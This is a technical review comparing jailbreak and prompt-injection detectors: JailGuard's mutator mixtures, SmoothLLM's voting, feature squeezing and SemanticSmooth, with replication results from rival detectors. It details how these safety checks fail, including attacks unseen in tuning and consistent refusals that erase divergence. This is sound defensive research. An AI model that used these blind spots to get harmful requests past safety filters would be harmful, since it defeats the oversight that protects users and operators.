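Pratap and colleagues found such a split with Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes text from the end of a prompt and sends each shortened copy to a safety filter. In each of 1,800 runs, the filter either passed every copy of the prompt (84.28% of runs) or flagged every copy (15.72%). They also report that votes on paraphrased copies tended to be all safe or all jailbroken. Shortened copies overlap heavily, so the Erase-and-Check result is only indirect evidence about random mutators, but the paraphrases are close to what a translation mutator produces.

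Benign inputs vary in the same way. If a few open-ended requests, such as the one for Telegram group names, cause most false alarms, requiring two odd answers instead of one would remove far fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

### Testing the two rules on the same variants

Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's variants but replaced the divergence score with SmoothLLM's vote, raising an alarm if the returned answer contained a refusal phrase. Accuracy fell from 86.14% to 73.82%, and recall from 86.10% to 41.80%. They also applied the divergence score to SmoothLLM's three kinds of edit: inserting characters, replacing characters with random ones, and overwriting a continuous patch of text. The table gives recall and a false-positive rate calculated from their precision and recall. For SmoothLLM's own rule, they used whichever number of copies between four and eight gave the best accuracy.

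| Variants | Decision rule | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's | Divergence | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| JailGuard's | Vote and refusal phrases | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| SmoothLLM, insert | Divergence | 83.2% | 22.8% |
| SmoothLLM, insert | Vote and refusal phrases | 43.5% | 5.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | Divergence | 84.5% | 35.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | Vote and refusal phrases | 45.0% | 6.1% |
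| SmoothLLM, patch | Divergence | 86.6% | 27.2% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | Vote and refusal phrases | 41.0% | 6.4% |

With every set of variants, divergence caught about twice as many attacks but also flagged far more benign prompts. With swapped characters, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections, so accuracy fell from 74.33% to 72.32%. A vote works better for heavy edits than a rule that one odd answer can trigger. If q were the same for every benign prompt, a q of only about 5% would produce the 35.8% false-alarm rate for swaps.

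Much of the difference in recall probably comes from prompt injection. Neither "Spam" nor "Not spam" contains a refusal phrase, so a vote over refusals can't tell them apart. A judge that looks for harmful content would fail too, because both answers are harmless. Divergence only requires that the answers change, so the designer doesn't need to know what a successful attack looks like.

Half of the text attacks in the collection are prompt injections. If the vote caught none of them, it must have caught about 84% of the jailbreaks to reach its overall recall of 41.80%. Zhang and colleagues confirm that refusal phrases missed injections in particular, but they don't report this test separately for the two families. The advantage of divergence on jailbreaks alone could therefore be much smaller than its overall advantage.

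The rules also had different false-positive rates. Comparing them fairly on JailGuard's variants would require raising the divergence threshold until the divergence rule flagged 4.8% of benign prompts, as the vote did, and then comparing recall. Divergence would presumably still detect more prompt injections than the vote, but its recall would be below 86.1%.

The vote added little in this test. Zhang and colleagues also tried picking one of the eight answers at random and checking it for refusal phrases. This caught 40.45% of attacks, compared with 41.80% for the vote. One would expect such a small gain if most attacks got refusals in nearly all of their variants or in almost none.

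## Ways of combining mutators

A detector's combination policy determines which mutators make the variants and how many each one makes. Feature squeezing applies every mutator in its pool to every image. JailGuard picks a mutator at random for each variant. SemanticSmooth, a later defence, trains a small network to choose rewrites that suit the prompt.

### Feature squeezing takes the largest change

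Xu and colleagues call their mutators squeezers, because each one turns many slightly different images into the same image. They used three types:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. At one bit, every gray pixel becomes either black or white.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.
- Non-local means finds patches in a wider area that resemble a given patch and replaces the patch with their average.

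These squeezers work on different attacks. Some attacks shift many pixels slightly. If an attacker can change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a nearly black pixel stays below the halfway mark, and one-bit rounding turns it black again. Other attacks change a few pixels by a lot. Rounding preserves those changes, but a median filter removes many of them.

The classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one for each label. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the list for the original image and the list for a squeezed copy. The total is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different label each time. With several squeezers, the score is the largest of these totals:

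score = max(d₁, d₂, …)

An operator doesn't know which attack will come, so Xu and colleagues use the maximum score across squeezers, which comes from the one that disrupts the attack most. They acknowledge that this may raise false alarms, because the maximum also selects the squeezer that most damages a benign image. JailGuard has the same drawback because it raises an alarm when any pair of answers diverges enough, which is the same as setting a threshold on the maximum divergence.

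The tests covered 11 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10's small color pictures and ImageNet's photographs. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount in one step, and BIM repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks minimize either the largest change to any pixel (CW∞), the overall size of the change (CW₂) or the number of pixels changed (CW₀). JSMA also changes few pixels. The CW and JSMA attacks target either the next label in the list or the classifier's least likely label.

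For each dataset, the table compares the single squeezer that has the highest overall detection rate with the best combination. The single squeezer is one-bit rounding for MNIST and a 2×2 median filter for the other two datasets. The MNIST combination uses both, and the other combinations add five-bit rounding and non-local means to the median filter.

| Attack | MNIST, single | MNIST, joint | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, joint | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, joint |
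|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 35.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 97.9% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 42.2% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 71.7% | 77.4% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| CW∞, next | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| CW∞, least likely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CW₂, next | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| CW₂, least likely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
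| CW₀, next | 55.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| CW₀, least likely | 56.3% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA, next | 100% | 100% | 83.7% | 83.7% | – | – |
| JSMA, least likely | 100% | 100% | 88.5% | 88.5% | – | – |
| All attacks | 90.3% | 98.2% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.9% |

Combining helped most on MNIST, where one-bit rounding missed almost half of the CW₀ images and the median filter caught most of them. On CIFAR-10, the overall gain was about five images out of some 540. No other squeezer beat the median filter on any attack there, so adding the others helped little. Every squeezer and the combination did badly against FGSM on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM makes changes too large for their squeezers to undo.

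They set thresholds from benign images alone, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. On new benign images, the combinations flagged 4.0% for MNIST and 4.9% for CIFAR-10, but 8.3% for ImageNet, so part of the ImageNet gain may come from a looser threshold. They also chose each combination based on its results against these same attacks.

Using one threshold for all squeezers can make the combination detect fewer adversarial images than a single squeezer does. On ImageNet, five-bit rounding barely changes benign predictions, so on its own it can use a threshold of 0.35, and it detects 95.7% of the "CW₂, next" images. The combination needs a threshold of 1.21, because its other squeezers disturb benign images more, and it detects only 91.5%. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better. Each squeezer would then need a higher threshold than it uses alone, since three squeezers that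 each flag a different 5% of benign images would together flag 15%.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, since none of the 11 attacks took the squeezers into account. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers broke one leading defence of the period within a year, and several others shortly after a major conference accepted them.

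### Why mixing broadens coverage

Suppose mutator A disrupts attack 1 with probability q = 0.5 and attack 2 with q = 0.02, while mutator B does the reverse. The detector runs eight variants and raises an alarm if at least one is disrupted, so it catches an attack with probability 1 − (1 − q)^8.

| How the detector makes eight variants | Attack 1 caught | Attack 2 caught |
|---|---|---|
| All with A | 99.6% | 14.9% |
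| All with B | 14.9% | 99.6% |
| A or B at random, with equal probability | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Four with A and four with B | 94.2% | 94.2% |

Mixing works because extra variants from the same mutator add less and less. Four variants from A catch 93.8% of attack 1, and four more raise that by only six percentage points. Making the second four with B instead lowers detection of attack 1 slightly but catches much more of attack 2.

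However, the benefit depends on the alarm rule. SmoothLLM's vote requires at least four disrupted variants out of eight. Under that rule, A alone stops attack 1 64% of the time, but the random mix stops attacks 1 and 2 only 13% of the time each, because its average q is only 0.26. A designer who uses a majority vote may therefore do better with one strong mutator than with a broad mix.

A detector that looks for disagreement misses a prompt injection when a strong mutator breaks it in every variant, because all the answers then agree. Mixing mutators also helps here. If a mutator that rarely disrupts the injection makes four of the eight variants, some answers will almost certainly still follow the planted text and disagree with the rest.

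### Random draws and fixed quotas

In the example, assigning four variants to each mutator catches more attacks than drawing mutators at random. Fixing the number of variants per mutator, in the same proportions as the random draw, never lowers recall if one disrupted variant is enough to raise an alarm and the variants' outcomes are independent of each other once their mutators are chosen.

To prove this, let sᵢ = 1 − qᵢ be the probability that an attack survives one variant from mutator i, and let wᵢ be that mutator's share of the N variants. With random draws, each variant leaves the attack working with probability Σ wᵢsᵢ, so the detector misses the attack with probability

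(Σ wᵢsᵢ)^N.

With quotas, mutator i makes exactly wᵢN variants, assuming that these are whole numbers. The detector then misses the attack with probability

Π sᵢ^(wᵢN) = (Π sᵢ^wᵢ)^N.

The first bracket contains the weighted arithmetic mean of the survival probabilities, and the second contains their weighted geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean (the AM–GM inequality), so quotas never miss more attacks. For two mutators with equal shares, this follows from (√s₁ − √s₂)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to (s₁ + s₂)/2 ≥ √(s₁s₂). In the example, the arithmetic mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.70. Raising both to the eighth power gives miss rates of 9.0% and 5.8%.

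The same proof applies to benign inputs if sᵢ is the probability that a mutated benign prompt keeps its original answer. Quotas therefore also raise the false alarm rate or leave it unchanged. The increase is small if the mutators disturb benign inputs about equally. Suppose one mutator changes the answer to a benign prompt with probability q = 0.01 and another with q = 0.07. An even random mix flags the prompt 27.9% of the time, and quotas of four each flag it 28.1% of the time. Including the second mutator raises the false alarm rate much more, since the first alone would flag the prompt only 7.7% of the time.

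Random draws can also leave a mutator out. A mutator drawn with probability 0.24 goes unused in all eight variants in 11% of runs (0.76^8). If only translation disrupts a certain attack, with q = 0.8, drawing translation with probability 0.24 catches the attack 82% of the time, while always making two translated variants catches it 96% of the time.

### JailGuard's tuned mixture

JailGuard makes eight variants of an input, picking a mutator for each at random with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues chose three mutators for text and three for images. The last column shows how often a given mutator would make none of the eight.

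| Input | Mutator | Probability | Absent from a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Targeted insertion | 0.52 | 0.3% |
| | Punctuation insertion | 0.24 | 11% |
| | Translation | 0.24 | 11% |
| Image | Gaussian blur | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| | Random rotation | 0.34 | 4% |
| | Random posterization | 0.21 | 15% |

Quotas of two punctuation variants, four targeted-insertion variants and two translations would closely match the text probabilities and ensure that every mutator appears in every run.

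Zhang and colleagues found the probabilities by search on the 70% of their data reserved for tuning. They had already run each mutator alone on these inputs and saved the variants and answers. An optimisation tool tried different pools and probabilities, drew saved answers in those proportions and calculated their divergence, repeating this until it found the best combination. Because the tool reused saved answers, the search required no new queries to the model. The tuning data came from the same collection of attacks as the test data, so the results provide little evidence about attacks of other types.

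The search left out some of the mutators that were most accurate on their own. Random grayscale and the vertical flip did best on images, but neither is in the image pool. On text, random deletion and targeted replacement were each more accurate alone than punctuation insertion or translation. A mutator can be worth including because it catches attacks that the others miss, or because it raises few false alarms, as punctuation insertion does.

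### How much the mixture gains

On text, JailGuard's mixture reached 86.14% accuracy, compared with 84.73% for targeted insertion, the best single mutator. Zhang and colleagues also tried three untuned mixtures. One used JailGuard's pool of mutators with random probabilities, one kept JailGuard's probabilities but applied them to random insertion, synonym replacement and random deletion, and one chose at random among all eight text mutators. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their precision and recall.

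| Mutators for text | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned mixture | 86.14% | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| Targeted insertion alone | 84.73% | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Same pool, random probabilities | 82.97% | 85.0% | 18.4% |
| Random choice among all eight | 82.31% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
| Different pool, same probabilities | 79.18% | 83.9% | 24.0% |

Compared with targeted insertion, the tuned mixture caught 278 more of the 4,000 attacks and flagged 137 more of the 6,000 benign prompts. This made it more accurate overall, but at these rates it would be less accurate than targeted insertion if attacks made up less than about a quarter of inputs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were attacks, it would catch about seven more attacks and raise about 226 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for targeted insertion would also catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, so these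 figures don't show which detector is better at a given false-positive rate.

Comparing the mixture with its individual mutators gives better evidence for mixing. Alone, the three text mutators catch an average of 77.0% of attacks and flag an average of 12.9% of benign prompts, weighted by how often JailGuard uses each one. Together they catch 86.1% and flag 13.8%. Recall rises by about nine percentage points and false alarms by only about one, as one would expect if different mutators disrupt different attacks.

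The image results follow the same pattern. Individually, the three mutators in the mixture catch about 76.5% of attacks on average and flag about 18% of benign inputs, while the mixture catches 88.25% and flags 20.7%. The mixture's accuracy is 82.90%, compared with 81.10% for random grayscale, the best single mutator. That difference is 18 inputs out of 1,000 and could easily be chance. The rise in recall is more convincing, since the mixture catches 46 more of the 400 attacks than random grayscale.

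Tuning mainly reduced false alarms. The three untuned text mixtures caught 83.5% to 85.0% of attacks, close to the tuned mixture's 86.1%, but they flagged 18.4% to 24.0% of benign prompts. The worst of the three included synonym replacement, the mutator that caused the most false alarms when used alone. If Zhang and colleagues assigned the probabilities in the order they list the mutators, synonym replacement produced about half of that mixture's variants.

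An untuned mixture that chose randomly among all eight mutators was less accurate than targeted insertion alone and slightly less accurate than random deletion alone. It did beat the average single mutator, which scored 81.1%. This may be the fairer comparison for a designer who has no attack examples and can't tell in advance which mutator will be best.

Zhang and colleagues also compared JailGuard with existing defences. Among the text defences, SmoothLLM with swapped characters was the most accurate, at 74.33%. Asking a language model to identify attacks caught 87.8% of them, slightly more than JailGuard, but also flagged 37.6% of benign prompts. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, caught 99.4% of attacks but flagged 94% of benign prompts.

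On images, the best rival was ECSO, which asks the multimodal model itself whether an input is harmful. It was 70.70% accurate and caught 34% of attacks. A detector that never flagged an input would be 60% accurate on either collection. Several of the rival text defences target only jailbreaks or only prompt injections, so a test that mixes the two in equal parts favors JailGuard.

### Errors that mixing causes

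Zhang and colleagues divided the mixture's errors into two groups. Most were on inputs that single mutators from the pool handled correctly. The single mutators also failed on the rest, such as the request for Telegram group names and the TAP prompt about carrying valuables across a border.

Mixing mutators can cause a false alarm even if each one works well alone. Suppose a user asks for a lettered list of wines. Punctuation insertion leaves the formatting instruction readable, so those variants all get lettered lists. Translation garbles the instruction, so the translated variants all get a paragraph of advice. The answers agree within each mutator, so neither mutator would raise an alarm alone. With the mixture, the detector compares lists with paragraphs, and their divergence may exceed the threshold.

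A detector could avoid the false alarm in the wine example by comparing answers only among variants from the same mutator, but it would then discard useful evidence. If translation disrupts an attack in every variant and punctuation insertion never does, the answers differ only between the two groups. Running the original prompt as well could help, since the detector could then check whether only one mutator produces answers that differ from the answer to the original prompt.

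Mixing can also cause missed attacks. Eight translated variants might include one that breaks a long role-play template, but the mixture makes only two translations on average and sometimes none. Quotas would ensure that every run includes translations, but two translations would still miss some attacks that eight would catch.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting every error in the first group would raise accuracy to 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images. By this count, the first group accounts for about 70% of the text errors and 89% of the image errors.

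A designer should expect far less than these upper bounds from better sampling. Reaching them would require picking the mutator that gives the right verdict for each input, which amounts to already knowing whether the input is an attack. If an input counts as recoverable when any one of three mutators gets it right, the bound is high even for random verdicts, since three independent coin flips would include at least one correct verdict on 87.5% of inputs.

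### Choosing rewrites for each prompt

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) present SemanticSmooth, which is designed to choose mutators according to the prompt. It makes ten rewritten copies of each prompt and uses a language model to judge whether each answer is a refusal. It then takes a majority vote, as SmoothLLM does, and doesn't raise an alarm when the answers disagree.

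The pool has seven rewrites, all of which a language model carries out on instruction:

- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translate the prompt into French
- summarize it
- paraphrase it
- convert it to Markdown, a simple formatting language

A mutator's effect depends heavily on the prompt. In one jailbreak, the attacker casts the model as a character who must commit mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. Summarizing removes much of this setting, while spell-checking barely changes it. When a jailbreak has a suffix of odd characters, spell-checking rewrites the suffix as ordinary English. Mild rewrites usually work better on benign prompts, although changing the tense can produce odd sentences such as "Wrote a detailed review of the movie".

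A policy network reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each rewrite. It consists of an existing sentence encoder, which turns the prompt into a vector, followed by one trainable layer. Ji and colleagues trained it to maximize

E_attack[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E_benign[CORRECT(F(T(x)))].

Here x′ is a jailbreak, x is a benign prompt, T is a rewrite drawn from the network's probabilities, and F is the target model. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers the forbidden request and −1 if it refuses. CORRECT is 1 if the model answers the benign prompt correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Each term is an average, so the best possible total is 2.

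Training used policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method. In its basic form, the procedure repeats these steps:

1. The network reads a training prompt and draws one rewrite.
2. The target model answers the rewritten prompt.
3. The answer receives a reward of 1 or −1.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network in the direction of reward × ∇ log π(T|x), where π(T|x) is the probability the network gave to that rewrite. A reward of 1 makes the same choice more likely for similar prompts, and −1 makes it less likely.

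The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible. The training set had 50 prompts each from PAIR, GCG (which searches for a suffix of odd characters), and InstructionFollow (a benign collection).

Ji and colleagues compute the reward from one rewritten copy at a time because this makes training more efficient than scoring a full vote. But this reward includes no bonus for variety. For any one prompt, the expected reward is the average of the seven rewrites' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when the network always picks the best rewrite. Training therefore pushes the network to select one rewrite for each kind of prompt rather than mix several.

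The trained network behaved largely this way. Its probabilities were fairly concentrated on summaries and Markdown for jailbreaks, and on spelling or tense changes for benign prompts. The table gives results for Vicuna-13B, an open language model. The first three columns show the share of 50 jailbreaks that succeeded, so lower is better. InstructionFollow measures how often answers meet stated requirements, such as using only lower-case letters. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

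| Rewrites | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Spell-check only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Summarize only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random choice among seven | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Policy network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, was not among the training attacks.

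The random mixture let through more attacks of every type than summarizing alone. The same was true on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, across all eight combinations of model and attack that Ji and colleagues tested. This fits the earlier calculation, in which adding weaker mutators lowers the chance of winning a majority vote.

The policy network was at least as safe as summarizing in all eight of those tests, but it led by at most eight percentage points, or four prompts out of 50. Its advantage was larger on benign prompts. On Vicuna, it scored 21 points higher than summarizing on AlpacaEval, close to the score with no defence. It preserved quality less well on Llama 2, where InstructionFollow fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. Those 50 jailbreaks also came from attacks on the undefended model. When Ji and colleagues attacked the defended Vicuna directly, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%.

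Choosing rewrites for each prompt makes the defence depend on recognizing attacks. If a new jailbreak resembles an ordinary request, the network may only correct its spelling or change its tense. Spell-checking every copy still let through about half of the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna.

A detector like JailGuard could use a similar network to avoid some of the errors that mixing causes, but the network would need a different reward. It would have to learn to make answers disagree on attacks and agree on benign prompts, so training would have to score whole sets of variants rather than one answer at a time.

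## Results on attacks outside the tuning data

JailGuard's text mixture catches 86.1% of attacks, but Zhang and colleagues tuned it with examples of nearly every attack type. The figure therefore measures how many known types one group of settings can cover, and is weak evidence about types missing from the tuning data.

### What JailGuard's own test measures

Zhang and colleagues included the 70% of the dataset they tuned on in their main results, so they had also used about 7,000 of the 10,000 text inputs behind the overall text accuracy of 86.14% to choose the settings. If accuracy on those 7,000 were one point above the overall figure, accuracy on the other 3,000 would be 83.8%. The real gap is probably small, because they tuned only a few numbers and many thresholds gave similar accuracy.

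The range of attack types matters more than this overlap. The random split left almost no type out of the tuning part. Even for DeepInception, which has only two prompts in the collection, there was a 91% chance that at least one would land in the tuning part. Scoring JailGuard only on the other 3,000 inputs would therefore still test it on new prompts from attack methods already in the tuning part.

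Knowledge of the attacks also shaped the mutators. Zhang and colleagues wrote the targeted mutators in response to attacks that got past their random edits, and targeted insertion now produces about half of JailGuard's text variants. Removing role-play templates from the tuning data would not remove their influence on the mutator's design. A completely clean test would need attacks that the designers had not examined when they wrote the mutators.

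Covering many known attack types is still useful. With one pool of mutators and one threshold, JailGuard caught more than 70% of attacks in ten of the 12 text types, including both jailbreaks and prompt injections. ECSO, the best competing method on images, caught 18% to 48% of image attacks, depending on the type. But Zhang and colleagues chose JailGuard's settings with access to all the types, and they warn that it may not perform as well on unseen ones.

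### Holding out one attack type

A leave-one-attack-type-out test would measure the claim directly.

1. Remove every example of one attack type from the tuning data.
2. Choose the pool, probabilities and threshold from what remains.
3. Freeze the settings, then run the detector on the removed type and on benign inputs that played no part in the tuning.
4. Record recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%.
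5. Put the examples back, tune again, and see how much recall improves on fresh prompts of that type.
6. Repeat for every type.

The improvement in step 5 measures how much the mixture loses by not being tuned on the attack. To find out whether combining mutators helps with unfamiliar attacks, the tester would also need to choose the best single mutator using the same reduced data and run it on the removed attack type. A mixture could lose recall on a new attack and still beat the single mutator the designer would otherwise have chosen.

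Some attack types are too closely related to remove from the tuning data one at a time. GPTFuzz generates its prompts by mutating human-written templates, so a detector tuned on the templates has in effect been tuned on GPTFuzz too. TAP and PAIR both refine a fluent prompt over many rounds, and the combined injection attack reuses the other injection methods. A strict test would remove each of these groups together and use more than two DeepInception prompts.

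None of the five research questions in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation covers attacks outside the tuning data. They could test this with little extra work by repeating their search on the saved answers, leaving out one attack type.

The result could differ noticeably from the headline figure. Translation catches long templates well but raises many false alarms. If the tuning data had no long role-play attacks, translation would bring less benefit to offset those false alarms, and the search might leave it out. The resulting pool of character edits would then be tested on long templates, the attacks they detect worst.

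The untuned mixtures caught nearly as many attacks as the tuned one, so recall may not depend much on the exact settings. The comparison can't show this conclusively, because the untuned mixtures used mutators and a threshold that Zhang and colleagues had developed on the same attack types.

### Tests by other researchers

Three papers that propose rival detectors compare them with JailGuard. All three test it on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text, and report AUROC.

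*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of prompts and three models. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions in plain text. FigTxt and FigImg both come from FigStep, an attack that puts a forbidden request into a picture. FigTxt presents the requests as text, and FigImg uses the pictures. MM-SafetyBench has pictures that contain written words, pictures from an image generator, and combinations of both. For the two image sets, the benign inputs came from MM-Vet, a collection of general questions about pictures. The table shows JailGuard's AUROC, with HiddenDetect's average for comparison.

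| Prompts | LLaVA-1.6-7B | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.662 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| FigTxt | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.724 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.772 |
| FigImg | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.655 |
| JailGuard's average | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.684 |
| HiddenDetect's average | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |

JailGuard did better than chance everywhere, but never well enough for an operator who needs few false alarms.

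It did far worse when *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, again with MM-Vet as the benign set. AUROC was 0.471 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.518 on FigStep, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.803 on JailBreakV-28K, a large collection that includes text jailbreaks carried over from language models. The JailDAM detector scored about 0.95 or 0.96 on all three.

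*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports a third test, which mixes text and images and takes benign inputs from several sources. It gives JailGuard's AUROC and its results at the default thresholds.

| Target model | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.0% | 21.6% | 0.762 |
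| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1% | 51.9% | 0.440 |

On LLaVA, JailGuard caught nearly as large a share of attacks as in Zhang and colleagues' own image test, where recall was 88.25%. But it flagged over a third of benign inputs, compared with about a fifth in their test. On Qwen, its AUROC was 0.440, so a random benign input had a higher divergence than a random attack more often than not. The choice of threshold can't explain this, because AUROC covers every threshold. Either the mutators disturbed benign inputs more than they disturbed attacks, or the attacks got unusually consistent answers.

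### Which attacks were new to JailGuard

A natural reading of these results is that JailGuard fails on attacks it wasn't tuned for. The details don't support that so neatly.

Nian and colleagues got one of JailGuard's worst scores when they tested it on MM-SafetyBench, although both the source of the attacks and the family of models were familiar. Zhang and colleagues had taken all 200 of their typographic attacks, in which a picture contains the dangerous words, from that benchmark, and had tuned JailGuard's image settings on MiniGPT-4. Something other than novelty must therefore have caused the poor score.

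FigStep differs a little more from JailGuard's tuning data. It also puts text in an image, but it asks the model to fill in the items of an empty numbered list. The adversarial images in the contrastive-scoring test are of a type included in the tuning data. The text jailbreaks in JailBreakV-28K resemble the templates in JailGuard's text data, which may be why JailGuard did best on them in Nian and colleagues' test.

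The unsafe questions in XSTest differ from the tuning data in another way, because they are dangerous questions asked outright. They contain no template or odd string for a mutator to break, so there is no particular reason to expect JailGuard to catch them.

In the HiddenDetect figures for LLaVA, JailGuard scored 0.859 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.715 on FigImg. The gap probably has more to do with the two sets of prompts than with which attacks JailGuard was tuned on, because every other baseline also did better on MM-SafetyBench than on FigImg, on all three models. One of those baselines was a perplexity detector, which has no mutators to tune.

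The target models differed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning the mutators and probabilities for each system, but Jiang and colleagues used every baseline's default configuration, and the contrastive-scoring test used JailGuard's default pool and thresholds. These results are good evidence that the default settings don't work reliably on new models, although they can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a new attack.

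### What the rival detectors had seen

The competing detectors also had advantages. HiddenDetect, for example, was set up using a few prompts that included the formats of both image attacks in the test. It measures how closely the target model's internal activity while processing a prompt matches words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". This involves no training in the usual sense, but Jiang and colleagues used six safe and six unsafe prompts to decide which layers of the model to read. One of the unsafe prompts is an instruction to carry out an activity written at the bottom of a picture, which is the typographic format in MM-SafetyBench. Another uses FigStep's empty numbered list.

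The case that JailDAM works without attack examples is stronger than the case for JailGuard, because JailDAM trains only on benign inputs. Nian and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn safety policies into lists of dangerous concepts, about 40 for each category of harm. A small network then learns how benign inputs relate to those concepts, and the detector flags inputs that don't fit the pattern. It also replaces rarely used concepts as new inputs arrive.

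JailDAM performs worse when benign inputs are unfamiliar. In a test reported in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, it learned from 80% of MM-Vet and distinguished the remaining 20% from MM-SafetyBench attacks with an AUROC of 0.913. When the test also included medical images and text-only instructions, AUROC fell to 0.706 and precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of attacks, but it flagged many harmless inputs because they were unlike its training data. A test that holds out attack types but keeps familiar benign inputs would miss this problem.

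The same paper comes closest to a proper held-out test when it evaluates its own detectors. These are trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs, and they score a new input by whether its internal representation is closer to the benign or the malicious examples. Two of the three kinds of attack in JailBreakV-28K were used for training, and only the third, FigStep, was used for testing. The other test datasets were also absent from training. The better of the two detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA and 0.981 on Qwen.

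These detectors also failed on a kind of attack absent from their training data. In a separate test on LLaVA, their reported accuracy was 11.2% on jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns of conversation. Five to ten examples of these attacks were enough to improve the results greatly. Reading a model's internal state evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognize a new kind of attack, although it may learn quickly once someone finds a few examples.

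A detector's score can change considerably when another group tests it. Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.846 for HiddenDetect on FigStep pictures, using LLaVA-1.6-7B and benign data from MM-Vet. Nian and colleagues got 0.577 with the same model and benign data. On MM-SafetyBench, HiddenDetect's score fell from 0.997 in the first group's test to 0.827 in the second's. Differences in sampling or implementation can evidently shift results this much, and I see no reason to think JailGuard's results are less sensitive to them. The ranking of the two detectors also depends on who runs the test and on which model. In the contrastive-scoring test on InternVL3, JailGuard scored slightly higher than HiddenDetect, at 0.762 against 0.759.

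### Attacks that always work or always fail

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* cautions that its JailGuard settings might be suboptimal. It adds that, more fundamentally, JailGuard's success depends heavily on how safe the target model already is.

Suppose an attack either succeeds or gets a refusal, all the successful answers resemble one another, and so do all the refusals. With disruption rate q and N independent variants, the answers disagree unless all the variants succeed or all of them fail:

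P(disagreement) = 1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N.

The table gives the result for eight variants.

| Disruption rate, q | Chance that the answers disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 14.9% |
| 0.10 | 57.0% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% |
| 0.90 | 57.0% |
| 0.98 | 14.9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Disagreement is most likely when the attack barely succeeds or barely fails. The same prompt can fall in the middle of the table for one model and at either end for another. A weaker model may answer every variant, so that q is close to 0, while a model with stronger safety training may refuse them all, so that q is close to 1.

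In the replication, FigStep often worked on LLaVA whatever the mutators did to it, while Qwen mostly refused the adversarial images. Both outcomes leave little divergence to detect. The refusals are harmless in practice, but a test that labels every malicious input as an attack counts them as misses.

JailGuard has a separate rule for unanimous refusals that should catch such attacks, but the replication doesn't mention it. As described, the replication's procedure flags an input only when the divergence exceeds the threshold. If the team left the rule out, its figures understate what the full detector would catch, particularly on models that refuse often. The paper acknowledges that it may have underestimated JailGuard because of consistent refusals.

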